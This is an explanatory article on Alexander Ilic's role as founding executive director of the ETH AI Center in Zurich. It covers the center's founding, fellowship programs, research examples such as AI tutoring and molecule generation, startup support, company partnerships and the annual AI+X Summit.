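# Alexander Ilic and the building of the ETH AI Center

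## The founding of the ETH AI Center and Ilic's part in it

The ETH AI Center is the university-wide hub for research on artificial intelligence (AI) at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. It opened on 20 October 2020. Alexander Ilic, an entrepreneur in computer vision (software that interprets images), was its first executive director, and Andreas Krause, a professor of machine learning, was its chair. More than 120 professors now belong to it. Since 2023, it has worked with the AI center of EPFL, the other federal institute, in Lausanne, on the Swiss AI Initiative, a program to build large AI models and publish them openly.

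The Swiss federal government founded ETH Zurich in 1854. The university has 16 departments, about 27,000 students and just over 500 professors, most of them in science, engineering and mathematics. By 2020, ETH had taught AI and done research on it for years, in fields from computer science to architecture, according to *Healthy newborns thanks to artifical intelligence*, an article in the 2020 annual report of the ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes. Krause wanted to add work that no single department would naturally take on. One of his examples was what a neural network must look like to solve problems in chemistry, where the chemist cannot just use an existing method and the AI researcher does not know the chemistry. Ilic made the same case in Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence won’t replace humans*, an interview soon after the opening, saying that the application should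 change the AI and the changed AI should open up new applications.

As an example of what it had in mind, the university pointed to an app that predicts jaundice in newborn babies 48 hours before the first symptoms, from only four indicators. The example is awkward because AI researchers and doctors had developed the app together before the center opened, so this kind of collaboration evidently did not need a center. The argument for the center has to be that such collaboration was harder and rarer than it should have been. In ETH Zurich's *ETH opens new centre for AI research* (2020), the press release for the opening, the university did blame different ways of thinking and ignorance of the other side's specialist knowledge.

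### Ilic before 2020

Ilic had already moved between universities and companies several times. According to *Alexander Ilic*, a biography from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation concerned with emerging science, he has a master's degree from the Technical University of Munich and a doctorate from ETH. He also completed a habilitation, a further qualification after the doctorate that is common in German-speaking countries, at the University of St. Gallen. He has the title "PD" (Privatdozent) because of this qualification.

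Ilic co-founded Dacuda, a computer-vision spin-off from ETH. Magic Leap, an American maker of mixed-reality goggles, bought Dacuda in 2017, and Ilic ran Magic Leap's Swiss operation from February of that year until August 2020. He built up two research and development centers for the company, one in Zurich for computer vision and deep learning and one in Lausanne for photonics.

That last job probably mattered most for the appointment. ETH wanted the new center to host joint research projects and help startups as well as bring researchers together, and Ilic had just spent three and a half years assembling technical teams for a company in the same city. Krause gave similar reasons, calling Ilic a successful AI entrepreneur who knew the academic world and had a strong network in the field.

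### From the invitation to the opening

It is unclear who first proposed the center. ETH Zurich did not name a proposer in its release or say when its leadership approved the plan. Detlef Günther, then vice president for research, spoke for the leadership about what the center would do, but not about how it came into being.

Ilic's time at Magic Leap ended in August 2020. On 9 October he and Krause sent out an invitation to the opening of the "newly founded" center, signing as executive director and chair, so ETH had founded the center and Ilic had accepted his post by then. They already mentioned 29 professorships, dedicated premises and new fellowship programs. The invitation survives on the website of the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology, a group that works on the social consequences of new technology. The inauguration, a two-hour online event, followed on 20 October.

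Ilic's previous job ended six to ten weeks before that invitation. This is very little time to sign up 29 professors from seven departments, find rooms and set up fellowships. Either Ilic started work on the center while he was still at Magic Leap, or Krause and others at ETH had done much of the groundwork before he came. The second seems more likely, though ETH's own account leaves both possible.

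The Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology said that it and its members had advocated the creation of such a center since 8 July 2018, when it sent a letter to Lino Guzzella, then ETH's president, and Sarah Springman, then its rector. The group also published the message of congratulation that its president, Daniel Stauffacher, sent to Guzzella's successor, Joël Mesot, on 9 October 2020. In it, Stauffacher described the 2018 letter as a proposal for a "Chair for Ethics and Technology". This would have been a professorship in the ethics of technology in general, which is much smaller than a hub for all departments. The proposal was related to the center, but Stauffacher did not say in his message that it had led to the center's creation. ETH did not mention the group in its release.

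### Was Ilic a founder?

When the center opened in 2020, ETH Zurich introduced Ilic as its new executive director. Krause said he was delighted that Ilic had "agreed to take on this role", which suggests that someone else had already defined it. Greater Zurich Area, the region's investment-promotion agency, called him managing director, as did *Swiss research excellence for trustworthy AI*, an interview by SwissCore, the Swiss research community's liaison office in Brussels. Nobody who wrote about the opening in 2020 seems to have called him a founder.

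The word "co-founder" comes from later biographies. A GESDA entry marked 2024 lists Ilic as executive director and co-founder. DLD, a conference organizer that hosted him on a panel in 2023, does the same in its speaker profile, *Alexander Ilic*. Such profiles are usually based on text the speaker supplies, so the two are probably not independent. Neither names the other founders or explains what the founding involved.

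There is still some case for calling Ilic a co-founder. He signed the invitation, was in post on the first day, and told Swissinfo that "we have set up this centre", although a new director could easily say "we" and mean the university. In the startup world, where Ilic had made his career, people commonly call someone a co-founder if they were there before the launch and built the operation. A center inside a public university is different because the university creates it, its professors give it substance, and nobody owns a founder's share.

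"Founding executive director" would be an accurate description of Ilic on any reading. "Co-founder" is fair if it means one of the people who got the center running. The evidence from 2020 does not support the stronger claim that he thought of the center or steered it through ETH's approval, and Krause's remark is some evidence against it.

### Who does what

The clearest description of the division of labor comes from a February 2025 advertisement for a co-director (ETH AI Center, 2025). The co-director would work with the executive director to help the chairman define and carry out the strategy. The chair is a professor who also runs a research group, so the role involves scientific leadership and general direction, while the directors handle daily management.

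The co-director's duties covered the budget, the center's staff, the allocation of engineers and project managers among projects, and fundraising, including the main relationship with the ETH Foundation, which raises donations for the university. One would expect an executive director to do much of this work. The center linked the new post to the recent launch of the Swiss National AI Institute, its partnership with the EPFL AI Center, and the job seems to have become too big for one person. The executive director kept direct responsibility for at least part of the organization. According to the center's 2026 job advertisement *Academic Programs Lead*, the head of the unit for education programs and research support reports to the executive director.

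The center also has a steering committee. When a Swissinfo interviewer asked about public resistance to AI, Ilic said that a professor of ethics sat on the committee and made sure the center's work kept to basic principles. He did not say what else the committee decided or whether it could overrule him.

This committee is separate from the one that governs the national Swiss AI Initiative, in which ETH and EPFL have equal voting power. The ETH AI Center and EPFL AI Center list three professors, Krause, Ana Klimovic and Siddhartha Mishra, as ETH's voting members. They list Ilic on a separate executive committee, with no vote marked beside his name.

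The same list, which carries a 2026 copyright date, is also the best evidence that Ilic was still at the center that year, though it gives only his affiliation, not his job title. The center advertised for an assistant to its "Executive Director and Co-Director" in April 2025 and again in May 2026 (ETH AI Center, 2026), but it did not name the holder of either post. Ilic very probably remained executive director into 2026, though it is less certain that he still held the post at the end of the year.

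### Growth, staff and premises

The center opened with 29 professors from seven departments, and Ilic told a press conference that he wanted 100 in the near future. The ETH Board counted 81 professorships from 16 departments in its annual report for 2020. According to the ETH Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021), there were about 102 by 6 December 2021, again from all 16 departments.

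Growth then slowed. The center reported having over 120 professors in both February 2025 and May 2026. That is nearly one in four ETH professors, and with every department already represented, the center had less room to grow.

Some of the early jump from 29 to 81 may reflect a difference in who was counted. In October 2020 ETH Zurich distinguished core members, who specialized in fundamental AI topics such as machine learning and perception, from associate members, who could come from any department, from other institutions or from companies. The 29 were core members only. The ETH Board did not make the distinction when it reported 81 a few months later, so its figure may include associate members. The rise from 81 to 102 is probably a better guide to how fast professors were joining.

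These professors are affiliated with the center but keep their posts and research groups in their departments. Julia Vogt, one of the scientists behind the work on jaundice, is a professor of medical data science and a member of the center, but her research would exist without it.

The same caution applies to the more than 1,500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the center's advertisements. In 2026 the ETH AI Center described them as "associated", a word missing from its February 2025 advertisements. That is about 12 per professor, a plausible size for a research group, so the center seems to be counting everyone who works for its members. It selected far fewer researchers itself. In December 2021 its fellowship program, funded by private donors and the Heidi Ras Foundation, supported 17 doctoral students and 8 postdocs.

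The center's own staff is small compared with the network around it. The ETH AI Center told applicants in 2025 that the co-director would lead a team of more than 20 people, with groups for research and center operations, innovation and entrepreneurship, and outreach and communications. Ilic directed this staff. When the center calls itself one of the largest in Europe, it is counting the professors and their groups, most of whom answer to their departments rather than to him.

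The center had so few people of its own that it depended on researchers from other groups coming in, and Ilic considered a building very important. He told SwissCore that the center needed a physical space because spontaneous ideas come up when motivated people meet over coffee. The doctoral fellows had their main offices in the center's rooms in Zurich's university district, and the center also invited startups in. But it opened during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Ilic admitted to Swissinfo that the departments had not been able to meet as often as he would have liked.

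ETH had already planned a move in 2022, according to Swissinfo, to larger offices and laboratories in the Andreasturm, a tower in Oerlikon in the north of the city. The center has since moved to Oerlikon, where it holds weekly academic talks on Tuesdays before lunch during the semester. Each speaker has 15 to 30 minutes, and the rest of the hour is for questions and meeting people.

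## How the center joins AI with other fields and trains researchers

Ilic told Swissinfo that he wanted the departments under one roof so that work on applications could change the fundamentals of AI. Besides his chemistry example, Krause gave the ETH Board an example from industry, the problem of how to design reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) so that it can use a factory's data effectively and safely.

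The center seems to have reserved the label "AI+X", in which X stands for the field joined with AI, for events. In an October 2021 article, which Science|Business republished, ETH used it for an event series, the workshops in that series and its closing summit. To describe research, the center used the terms "AI foundations" and "impact areas" in 2020, and "application areas" in later calls for fellows.

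ETH's launch example, the jaundice app, illustrates only half of the idea. About 60 percent of newborns show symptoms of jaundice, and it becomes critical in roughly a tenth of them, according to ELLIS's *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020), a copy of the launch announcement posted by a European research network that the center belongs to. Light therapy works well, but hospitals now send babies home so early that the symptoms may appear only there, so the app's early warning would be useful.

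Vogt told the ETH Board that for such projects she builds a first model from what doctors already know about a disease. She then gives it to them as an app, which they use to collect data and see a patient's risk. The jaundice project was still at the research stage at the end of 2020. Medicine clearly shaped this model, but ETH did not suggest that the work had changed AI methods more generally, which was Ilic and Krause's more ambitious goal.

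### The doctoral fellowship

The center's main tool for joining two fields is a person who works in both. The ETH AI Center (2020) issued guidelines for its doctoral fellowships in the month it opened, with 10 to 15 places planned each year and a start by September 2021. Applicants needed a master's degree in computer science, physics, engineering, applied mathematics or another relevant field. They sent in a CV, transcripts, the names of two or three referees and a letter of one or two pages about the research they wanted to do. The selection then took up to 14 weeks:

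1. In weeks 4 to 6, professors at the center assessed the written applications.
2. In week 6, a selection committee drew up the shortlist.
3. In weeks 8 to 12, candidates came to Zurich for an interview or had one online. They presented an earlier research project and answered questions about their proposed area and career plans. The center warned that it might also ask some of them to solve problems or write a few lines of code.
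4. In weeks 9 to 13, the committee chose the fellows.
5. In weeks 10 to 14, the center informed the applicants and their future supervisors.

Only then did the supervisor contact the fellow about finding a second adviser, setting a start date and writing a detailed research plan.

The committee mainly judged scientific aptitude, based on the applicant's record for their career stage, their potential, their competence in a core area of AI, and how well the research fitted the center's vision and the applicant's career goals. It also considered strengths relevant to the other field, the ability to work in a mixed team, interest in startups or technology transfer, and what the applicant would add to the center's community.

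In 2020, the center picked people for their ability in AI, gave them an AI professor, and then looked for a partner from another field. This is a good way to get strong AI students, but it is less clearly a good way to let chemistry or medicine reshape AI, because the chemist or doctor might join after the main question was settled.

The funding lasted three years, and the committee could extend it by up to a year, without another interview, for a fellow who was making good progress. Fellows were full-time ETH employees who also took courses, helped with teaching and reported on their progress. They could choose an entrepreneurial or industry track, which the center described as hands-on experience in turning research into practical impact, without specifying what the track included.

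### How the terms changed

The ETH AI Center had changed the terms by the 2025 intake, which took applications until November 2024. It kept the new terms in the call it published in October 2025 (ETH AI Center, 2025). *AI Admissions Scholarships 2027 At ETH Zurich Center For Foreign Applicants* (Morgan, 2026), an article on a scholarship website, gives the figures for the latest call, open from 15 September to 27 October 2026.

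| Start of fellowship | Doctoral places | Supervision | Salary in years one, two and three (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10–15 | An AI professor and a second adviser | ETH's standard rate |
| 2025 | 5–8 | Two professors with equal weight | 72,800; 78,000; 83,200 |
| 2026 | 5–8 | Two professors with equal weight | 73,100; 78,300; 83,500 |
| 2027 | About 8–12 | Two supervisors from different fields | 73,100; 78,300; 83,500 |

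The center did not explain in its calls why it had roughly halved the number of places. If Morgan's figure is right, it has since reversed part of the cut.

The change in supervision was probably smaller than it looks on paper. In 2020 the center promised every fellow a second adviser but called close collaboration with that person only "desired". Yet all of the first fellows worked in two research groups, according to the article in Science|Business. The later rule added equal standing for the two professors. Applicants could also name preferred mentors and choose interests in both AI and an area of application, so the other field was now included from the application stage.

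There is a loophole, though, because the two fields can both lie within the foundations of AI. Linus Kühne became a doctoral fellow in October 2025. His personal page, *Linus Kühne*, lists his supervisors as Jonas Peters of ETH's Seminar for Statistics and Fanny Yang of its Statistical Machine Learning group. The pairing may be excellent for his work on cause and effect in data, but statistics and statistical machine learning are much closer to each other than AI and pediatrics are.

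Fellows propose their own projects. In the October 2025 call, however, the center marked five topics as "supported by IBM Research", the research arm of the computer company:

- AI foundations for linear algebra
- AI agents that combine data from different sources
- three-dimensional representations for simulating physics
- very compact models that handle both images and text
- AI for quantum computing

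It did not say whether IBM would pay for these fellows, help supervise them or both. The call for 2025 had no sponsored topics, but it listed fairness and bias among the AI topics, and the future of work, ethics and policy among the applications. A year later the center had removed those entries and added "trustworthy AI systems", though it described both lists as incomplete.

### Postdocs, numbers and donors

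Postdoctoral fellows also have two supervisors and propose their own projects, but their fellowships normally last two years. For 2026, the ETH AI Center (2025) offered 5 to 8 postdoctoral fellowships, paying CHF 92,500 in the first year and CHF 97,200 in the second. Candidates had to finish their doctorates at least three months before starting. The center also recruits through a partnership with the Max Planck Society, a German research organization. *Fellowship Coordinator* (ETH AI Center, 2025), a job advertisement, lists this partnership among the center's three main fellowship programs.

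The center admitted 17 doctoral students in its first intake, in 2021, which was more than it had planned for. It does not seem to have published a running total of fellows since. If each of the five later intakes brought between 10 and 25 people, a rough guess is that there have been 75 to 150 fellows in all.

Money is one limit on the number of fellows. At the 2026 rates a doctoral fellow earns CHF 234,900 over three years, so an intake of 5 to 8 costs about CHF 1.2 million to 1.9 million in salaries alone. Donors have paid for much of this. The Heidi Ras Foundation and private donors funded the first intake, and by 2025 the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity, had joined them and was paying for at least two fellows. *Artificial intelligence*, the ETH Zurich Foundation's online appeal for more gifts, describes fellowships as one of the center's main pillars.

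### What the second field changed: two fellows

Jakub Macina was one of the center's first doctoral fellows. In 2021 he told the ETH Foundation that he wanted to combine AI with the learning sciences, the study of how people learn, and make education more personal and accessible. He studied the use of large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, as tutors.

In *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023), Macina and colleagues began by testing how well such models could teach, using two collections of tutoring conversations for language learners. The models performed adequately when there were few concepts to teach and few teaching strategies to choose from, but badly when the lesson was more open. Experts who tried the tutors found reasoning errors in 45 percent of the conversations.

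One obstacle was a shortage of good examples to learn from, because recording real lessons raises privacy problems and hired online workers tend to make poor tutors. For *MathDial* (2023), Macina, Nico Daheim and colleagues therefore had real teachers tutor a language model instructed to make the mistakes students commonly make in mathematics. They collected about 3,000 of these conversations, and the teachers labeled their own moves, such as asking a probing question or simply telling the student something.

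GPT-3, a leading model of the time, was good at solving the problems but bad at tutoring, because it gave students incorrect feedback or revealed the solution too early. The researchers then trained other models further on the teachers' conversations, which made those models better tutors. They scored a tutor on both how often the student reached the solution and how often the tutor gave it away.

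The learning sciences mattered most in this scoring. Teachers and education researchers care about scaffolding, which means giving a learner just enough help to take the next step. By that standard a correct answer can be bad teaching, whereas someone interested only in AI would naturally ask whether the model gets the answer right. Manu Kapur, an ETH professor of learning sciences and a co-author, is known for his work on "productive failure", in which students struggle with a problem before anyone explains it.

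Later papers took the same idea further. For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), Daheim, Macina and colleagues had teachers mark the first wrong step in about 1,000 student solutions. They then built systems that check for the mistake before the tutor replies, much as a teacher would, which made the replies more accurate and better targeted to the error. For *MathTutorBench* (2025), Macina and colleagues compared many models and found that those good at solving problems are not necessarily good at teaching. Those models are now old, so the testing method matters more than the scores. Interest in the approach has continued. *ConvoLearn* (2026), for example, is another dataset for training AI tutors on principles from the learning sciences.

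Macina's work therefore supports a modest version of Ilic's claim. Working on education changed what the researchers wanted the models to do, the data they trained them on and how they tested them, but they did not have to invent a new kind of model.

Riccardo De Santi's project comes closer to the stronger version. Krause, Niao He and Kjell Jorner supervise De Santi, who joined in December 2023 and works between computer science and digital chemistry. Models that generate molecules tend to produce variations on their training data, which is a drawback for chemists looking for a new drug or catalyst. *Talent for advanced AI* (Rietz, 2025), an article in the ETH Foundation's magazine, describes how De Santi showed a way to steer such models toward a mathematical measure of "surprise", so that they explore less familiar possibilities. The needs of chemistry thus led to a new method that could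 also serve architects or industrial designers, almost exactly as Krause had asked in 2020. In mid-2025, the method's first applications, in making catalysts, were still to come.

### Would the departments have done it anyway?

The best evidence that the fellowship matters comes from the people involved. *MathDial* credits Macina's fellowship with making the project possible. The researchers were in a position to know, although acknowledgements tend to be generous. The paper also thanks the Asuera Foundation and the ETH Foundation, and co-author Mrinmaya Sachan had grants of his own.

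The fellowship plausibly helps because fellows don't depend on a professor's grant for their salary. A professor who pays a doctoral student from a grant usually needs that student to work on the grant's topic. With a fellow, two professors can try something together without either giving up money or a place in the group. De Santi and Paola Malsot, a fellow who develops AI methods for mapping gene activity in tumors, both told Rietz that they had needed time to get used to labs with different research cultures. Malsot now considers the difference an advantage. But Rietz was writing for a magazine that raises money for ETH, which would be unlikely to report on a pairing that failed.

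None of this shows what would have happened without the center. Vogt and the doctors worked together before it existed. A fairer test would compare fellows with shortlisted applicants who narrowly missed out and joined an ordinary research group. One could also check whether the paired professors had published together before they shared a fellow, and whether they continued afterwards. The center must have most of the necessary records, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison. If the donors' magazine picked the best cases, my reading of them is too generous. Even so, the fellowship very probably led to some joint work, though how much is unknown.

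There is even less evidence for the benefits of the shared offices that Ilic recommended to SwissCore, and nobody appears to have traced a particular research result to an informal conversation there. The center has kept the offices, and fellows still had their primary desks in them in 2025. It makes sense for someone who answers to two labs to sit among others in the same position. In 2021 the center also took in an artist, Nora Al-Badri, and a curator, Adrian Notz, to explore how art engages with AI.

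### ELLIS, Stanford and computing power

The center also connects its researchers with other universities, mainly through the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). Scientists started this network in 2018 to keep strong machine-learning researchers in Europe. To become a local site, called a unit, an institution had to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years (ELLIS, 2020) and contribute at least €300,000 a year to joint activities such as exchanges and workshops. An international committee of scientists chose the units for their scientific excellence.

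Zurich was one of 30 units that ELLIS inaugurated on 15 September 2020, five weeks before the center opened. *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe* (2020), an announcement by the German AI research consortium Cyber Valley, lists Krause beside Zurich. ELLIS had already named ETH among its initial units that May, while Ilic was still at Magic Leap, so it was Krause and his colleagues who won the place. ETH now runs the unit through the center, according to ELLIS's *Unit Zurich*. ELLIS lists Ilic as unit coordinator, which suggests an organizing role.

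The main benefit for fellows is the chance to work abroad. In 2020 the center encouraged them to spend time at one of the 29 partner sites. ELLIS also has its own, stricter doctoral program, whose students have advisers in two European countries and spend at least six months with the one abroad, according to EPFL's *ELLIS PhD & Postdoc Program*. A center fellow with both supervisors in Zurich would not meet that requirement. By 2025 the network had grown to 42 units in 17 countries, according to ELLIS's annual review. In April 2026 ELLIS extended 25 units that had completed their first five years, probably including Zurich (ELLIS, 2026).

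Outside Europe, the center has an exchange program with Stanford University. It also runs the GPU starting grants of the Swiss National AI Institute. GPUs are the chips on which researchers train AI models, and some projects are not feasible without access to them. According to the center's 2026 advertisement for a head of academic programs, that person publicizes the grants, checks who is eligible and organizes review panels with the professors. The same person negotiates the exchange agreements, looks after the relationship with ELLIS and helps research groups write large funding proposals.

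## Startups, company partners and the AI+X Summit

Ilic told SwissCore in 2020 that Switzerland ranks high for innovation every year but produces hardly any big technology companies, and that many AI students get job offers before they graduate. He wanted the center to bring research and industry closer together and to encourage students to pursue startup ideas during their studies.

Six years later, American companies still recruit many of the best people trained at ETH and EPFL, for their Swiss offices or directly for the US, according to *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), an article in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche that draws on the newspaper NZZ. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. There are no exact figures for how many graduates they hire, but Krause told the NZZ that a large share of the ETH AI Center's graduates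 move to big technology companies. He considered this a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to develop and control its own technology.

This frank admission from the center's chair is only an impression, and it combines two different outcomes. A graduate who works at Google in Zurich still lives and pays taxes in Switzerland, and may later leave to start a company. One who moves to California will probably be gone for longer. Ilic's original complaint applies about equally to both, though, since neither graduate is building a Swiss company.

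Foreign firms also buy the companies that do get built. Magic Leap bought Ilic's startup, Dacuda, and Greater Zurich Area gave two more examples in an article about the center's partners. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, bought the ETH spin-off Fision in 2020 for its 3D models of bodies and clothes. Nautilus, an American maker of fitness equipment, bought Vay, which analyzes people's movements, in 2021. Both buyers became partners of the center. Both teams stayed in Zurich, and Zalando planned to build a team of more than a hundred specialists around Fision. This is good for jobs in the city, but it does not produce the large Swiss company that Ilic found missing.

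### Support for founders

The ETH AI Center's coordinator for founders scouts and screens people, then guides each startup from first contact to official affiliation, according to the job advertisement *Entrepreneurship Community Coordinator*. The coordinator also runs a program called AI Launchpad and looks for partners and service providers that could help the affiliated startups. *ETH AI Center*, the ETH Foundation's description for donors, calls the center an incubator.

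Researchers who want to found a company can also get advice. The center's entrepreneurship manager, Ann-Lauriene Haag, is a physicist who has started a company herself, according to venture.ch's *Ann-Lauriene Haag*. Startups can work in the center's rooms, and fellows can choose the entrepreneurial track.

Greater Zurich Area listed two young companies, Unique and Kaiko AI, as company partners of the center, alongside Zalando. Unique is a Zurich firm that makes software for sales teams, and Kaiko AI is a medical technology company in Amsterdam and Zurich that works on cancer research. The listing shows that they worked with the center, but not that the center helped create them.

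The AI Startup Center is separate from the ETH AI Center. Technopark Zürich, a science park that has hosted technology startups for more than 30 years, opened it on 5 February 2025 with 20 startup members. In *The AI Startup Center has officially launched* (2025), Technopark Zürich promised close collaboration with the ETH AI Center. But the park's foundation runs the AI Startup Center, according to Technopark Zürich's *AI Startup Center*, so its members are not the ETH center's startups. The foundation wants to bring together startups, an accelerator and established companies scouting for new technology in one place.

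Ilic's most clearly personal contribution to startup support was outside ETH, at Talent Kick, a program for master's and doctoral students at Swiss universities who want to try founding a company before they finish. The *Jahresbericht 2024* (annual report) of the Kick Foundation, the charity behind the program, lists "Alex Ilic" among the six members of the strategy committee. The committee oversees the program's content and finances and met four times in 2024.

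In the first semester, students attend bootcamps and workshops, receive coaching, and form teams, often with people from other universities. The best teams get CHF 5,000 and spend up to three more semesters testing their ideas with possible customers, investors and experienced founders. The program admitted 90 of 276 applicants in 2024. By the end of that year, 44 teams had reached its second milestone, and startups from the program had raised CHF 28 million in total.

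This fits Ilic's diagnosis because it reaches students before they have accepted a job. CHF 5,000 can't compete with a salary at Google, so the attraction must be mainly the co-founders and mentors. It is impossible to tell from a list of committee members how much of the design was Ilic's, but he was evidently working on the problem beyond his own center. The center helped host the program's graduation event in 2024.

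A doctoral student who wants to start a company usually needs some goodwill from their supervisor. In 2021 the center and the ETH Entrepreneur Club, a student group, launched the Dandelion Entrepreneurship Award for professors who encourage founders. Students, doctoral candidates and postdocs nominate the professors. Ilic told ETH Zurich that such professors were important for startups and for Swiss innovation. By 2024 Talent Kick had taken the lead in organizing the award at ETH and was working to extend it to other universities.

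ETH publishes yearly spin-off counts, but they cannot measure the center's effect on the number of new companies because they cover the whole university. ETH had been producing spin-offs since 1973 and has other offices that help founders.

- In 2023 ETH counted 43 new spin-offs, 12 of them with clear links to AI, according to Sciena's *ETH spin-offs*.
- In 2024 it counted 37, ten of them in AI and machine learning, according to *Start-up boom thriving* (2025).
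- In 2025 it counted 46 new companies, according to *ETH Zurich sees record number of new companies* (2026), but under a wider definition.

In 2025 ETH added the label "ETH Start-up" for companies that rely on what the founders learned at ETH but not on its research findings. The older label, "ETH Spin-off", is for companies based on those findings. There were 24 spin-offs and 22 startups that year. Some of those 22 would have been spin-offs under the old rules, so neither the spin-off count of 24 nor the combined total of 46 is comparable with figures from earlier years.

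The number of new AI companies seems not to have grown. Technology and software as a whole, including AI, made up 26 percent of the new companies in 2025, or about 12. That is no more than the number of AI companies alone in 2023, although there was much more interest in AI by 2025. But companies from ETH raised more money, CHF 540 million in 2025, which was 27 percent more than the year before. Of this, CHF 103 million went to Auterion, which makes software for drones.

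### How a company becomes a partner

In the center's early years, companies that wanted to become partners registered online and signed an agreement. They then attended a kick-off meeting to look for possible projects, and the center expected them to take part in workshops, events and a Slack community afterward. Ideally, a company would then work with ETH researchers on a specific topic. Greater Zurich Area cited the example of a four-year project with funding from Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency. Klaus Fuchs, then the center's director for industry collaborations, said four such projects had started in 2021 alone.

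Fuchs also required that partner companies want to do research themselves and understand the scientific community. More than 20 had joined by then. The consulting firm EY was one of the first, and Zalando followed. Viseca, a Swiss payment card company, joined with Contovista, a financial technology firm that gave ETH anonymized data. The data may have been worth more to the researchers than a fee, because real data is essential for developing AI and companies are reluctant to share it.

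The center seems to have applied its condition generously, since its partners included a law firm, a venture capital company and GS1 Switzerland, which maintains barcode standards. All three may have had research questions in mind. But according to Greater Zurich Area, consulting firms are traditionally interested in talent and the exchange of knowledge, and other partners may have joined for the same reasons.

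Access to talent is the part of the offer hardest to reconcile with Ilic's complaint, because the center wants its students to found companies but also introduces them to companies that would like to hire them. A partial defense is that a partnership helps a medium-sized Swiss firm more than it helps Google, since the Swiss firm has trouble getting noticed by ETH students and Google doesn't. This defense holds only if smaller Swiss firms are the ones that join.

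ETH and EPFL now run a joint program through the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), with one contact person for both universities. SNAI's *Industry Partnerships* describes three levels of partnership, and the EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI Faster, Further, Together* lists the companies at the upper two.

| Level | What a company gets | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| SME Circle | Free resources, help with using open AI models, research updates, meetings online and at conferences | Interested small and medium-sized firms |
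| SNAI Membership | Personal support, a presence at events, student challenges and projects, publicity | Audemars Piguet, Julius Baer, Google |
| Strategic partnership | Membership, a "research wallet" and a plan for donations to fellowships | Swisscom |

Swisscom is a telecommunications company, Audemars Piguet makes watches, and Julius Baer is a private bank. The institute gives no prices and does not define a research wallet, which is presumably money that the company sets aside for research over several years. EY, Zalando and Viseca are not on EPFL's list. They may have left, or may still have agreements with the ETH center alone.

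In the early years, a small firm had to want to do research to take part. The free circle lets it learn to use what the researchers have published, which is probably all that most small firms need.

### Company money and research independence

Companies may pay for research on some subjects and not others, and researchers may gradually drift toward the subjects with money. This is a more realistic worry than a company trying to suppress a result it dislikes, though that could also happen.

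The center's April 2026 advertisement for someone to run its company partnerships gives this worry some support. The first duty listed in the ETH AI Center's *Industry Partnership Lead* (2026) is to "drive revenue growth" by expanding third-party funding for the center and the SNAI, with targets tracked monthly, quarterly and annually. The center did not publish the targets. It asked for at least six years' experience in business development, partnerships or sales, and for someone comfortable closing a six-figure deal. A technical background was a plus but not required.

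A manager with monthly income targets has a reason to offer companies whatever they will pay for. The center's description of the work had also moved somewhat away from Fuchs's condition. It still included joint research, but the new manager would also help partners become "AI-native organizations", which sounds like consulting. This may take up professors' time more than it limits their independence.

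Google is the most delicate case. It gave the center CHF 500,000 in 2026, according to Netzwoche, which cited the NZZ, and supported three ETH doctoral researchers with money and mentors. It also recruits ETH graduates. The EPFL AI Center lists the evaluation of generative models, which produce text or images, among the research areas that the collaboration with Google supports. Because Google sells such models, researchers who evaluate them with its support have a conflict of interest, however honest they are, and readers of their results should know about it.

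Much of this has a good answer. The person who raises the money does not run the research. Professors have posts in their departments and can turn down a company's project without losing those posts, and the Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research. Fellows are more vulnerable because their contracts are short, but the center chooses them in open competition and they propose their own projects. A telecommunications company, a watchmaker and a bank are also unlikely to push research in the same direction.

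The known sums are not very large either. At the 2026 rates, Google's gift would pay two doctoral fellows for three years, which is small for a university with more than 500 professors. It is more substantial relative to the fellowship program, equaling between a quarter and two-fifths of the salary cost of one yearly doctoral intake.

The reply is more convincing about research results than about the choice of subjects. A professor who is free to refuse company money still has to find other money for a subject that no company cares about. The call for fellows that introduced the IBM-supported topics no longer listed fairness and bias, ethics or the future of work. This could easily be a coincidence, since the center called its lists incomplete, but it is also what one would expect if sponsors had some influence on the choice of subjects. It would be easier to judge if the SNAI stated on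 its partnership page how much each company pays and who picks the projects in a research wallet.

### The AI+X Summit

The center brings researchers, founders and companies together every year at the AI+X Summit in Oerlikon. The first summit, on 15 October 2021, marked the center's first anniversary. According to Greater Zurich Area's *3 flagship events under one roof uniting students, startups, professors, and professionals*, it shared the day with two events for young founders: the Entrepreneur Club's startup fair, Launch, and the final of InCube, a competition in which participants spend five days in a glass cube working on a single challenge. The center's *AI+X Series* also included smaller events on specialized subjects such as geobiology and the simulation of stars and galaxies.

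Other institutions joined the summit over time. In 2023 the Entrepreneur Club and the center organized it with ZHAW, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, which contributed workshops on AI in finance. DIZH, a joint digitalization program of the Zurich universities, describes the next year's contributions in its *Review of the AI+X Summit 2024* (2024). The University of Zurich ran sessions on responsibility and bias, and the Zurich University of the Arts let visitors talk to an AI character that responds to emotions. By 2025 the University of Zurich was also a co-organizer.

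The AI+X Summit is a one-day event with keynotes, panels, workshops and demonstrations. The organizers announced more than 150 speakers, 50 sessions and 55 exhibitors for 2 October 2025, according to *UZH.ai at the AI+X Summit 2025*. One session covered legal problems of AI, using self-driving cars and discrimination as examples, and another covered AI in medicine. More than 2,000 people attended, ZHAW reported in *Robots at the main stage of the "AI+X Summit"*.

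Some sessions were less enthusiastic about AI than one might expect. In a fully booked session on manufacturing, the main conclusions were that large language models cannot solve every problem, that factories need small models, and that knowledge of physics and the specific industry is crucial. Krause and Ilic had made a similar argument in 2020, that the application should shape the AI. Visitors could also steer the upper body of a humanoid robot called KAI, according to ZHAW's *CAI co-organised AI+X Summit 2025*.

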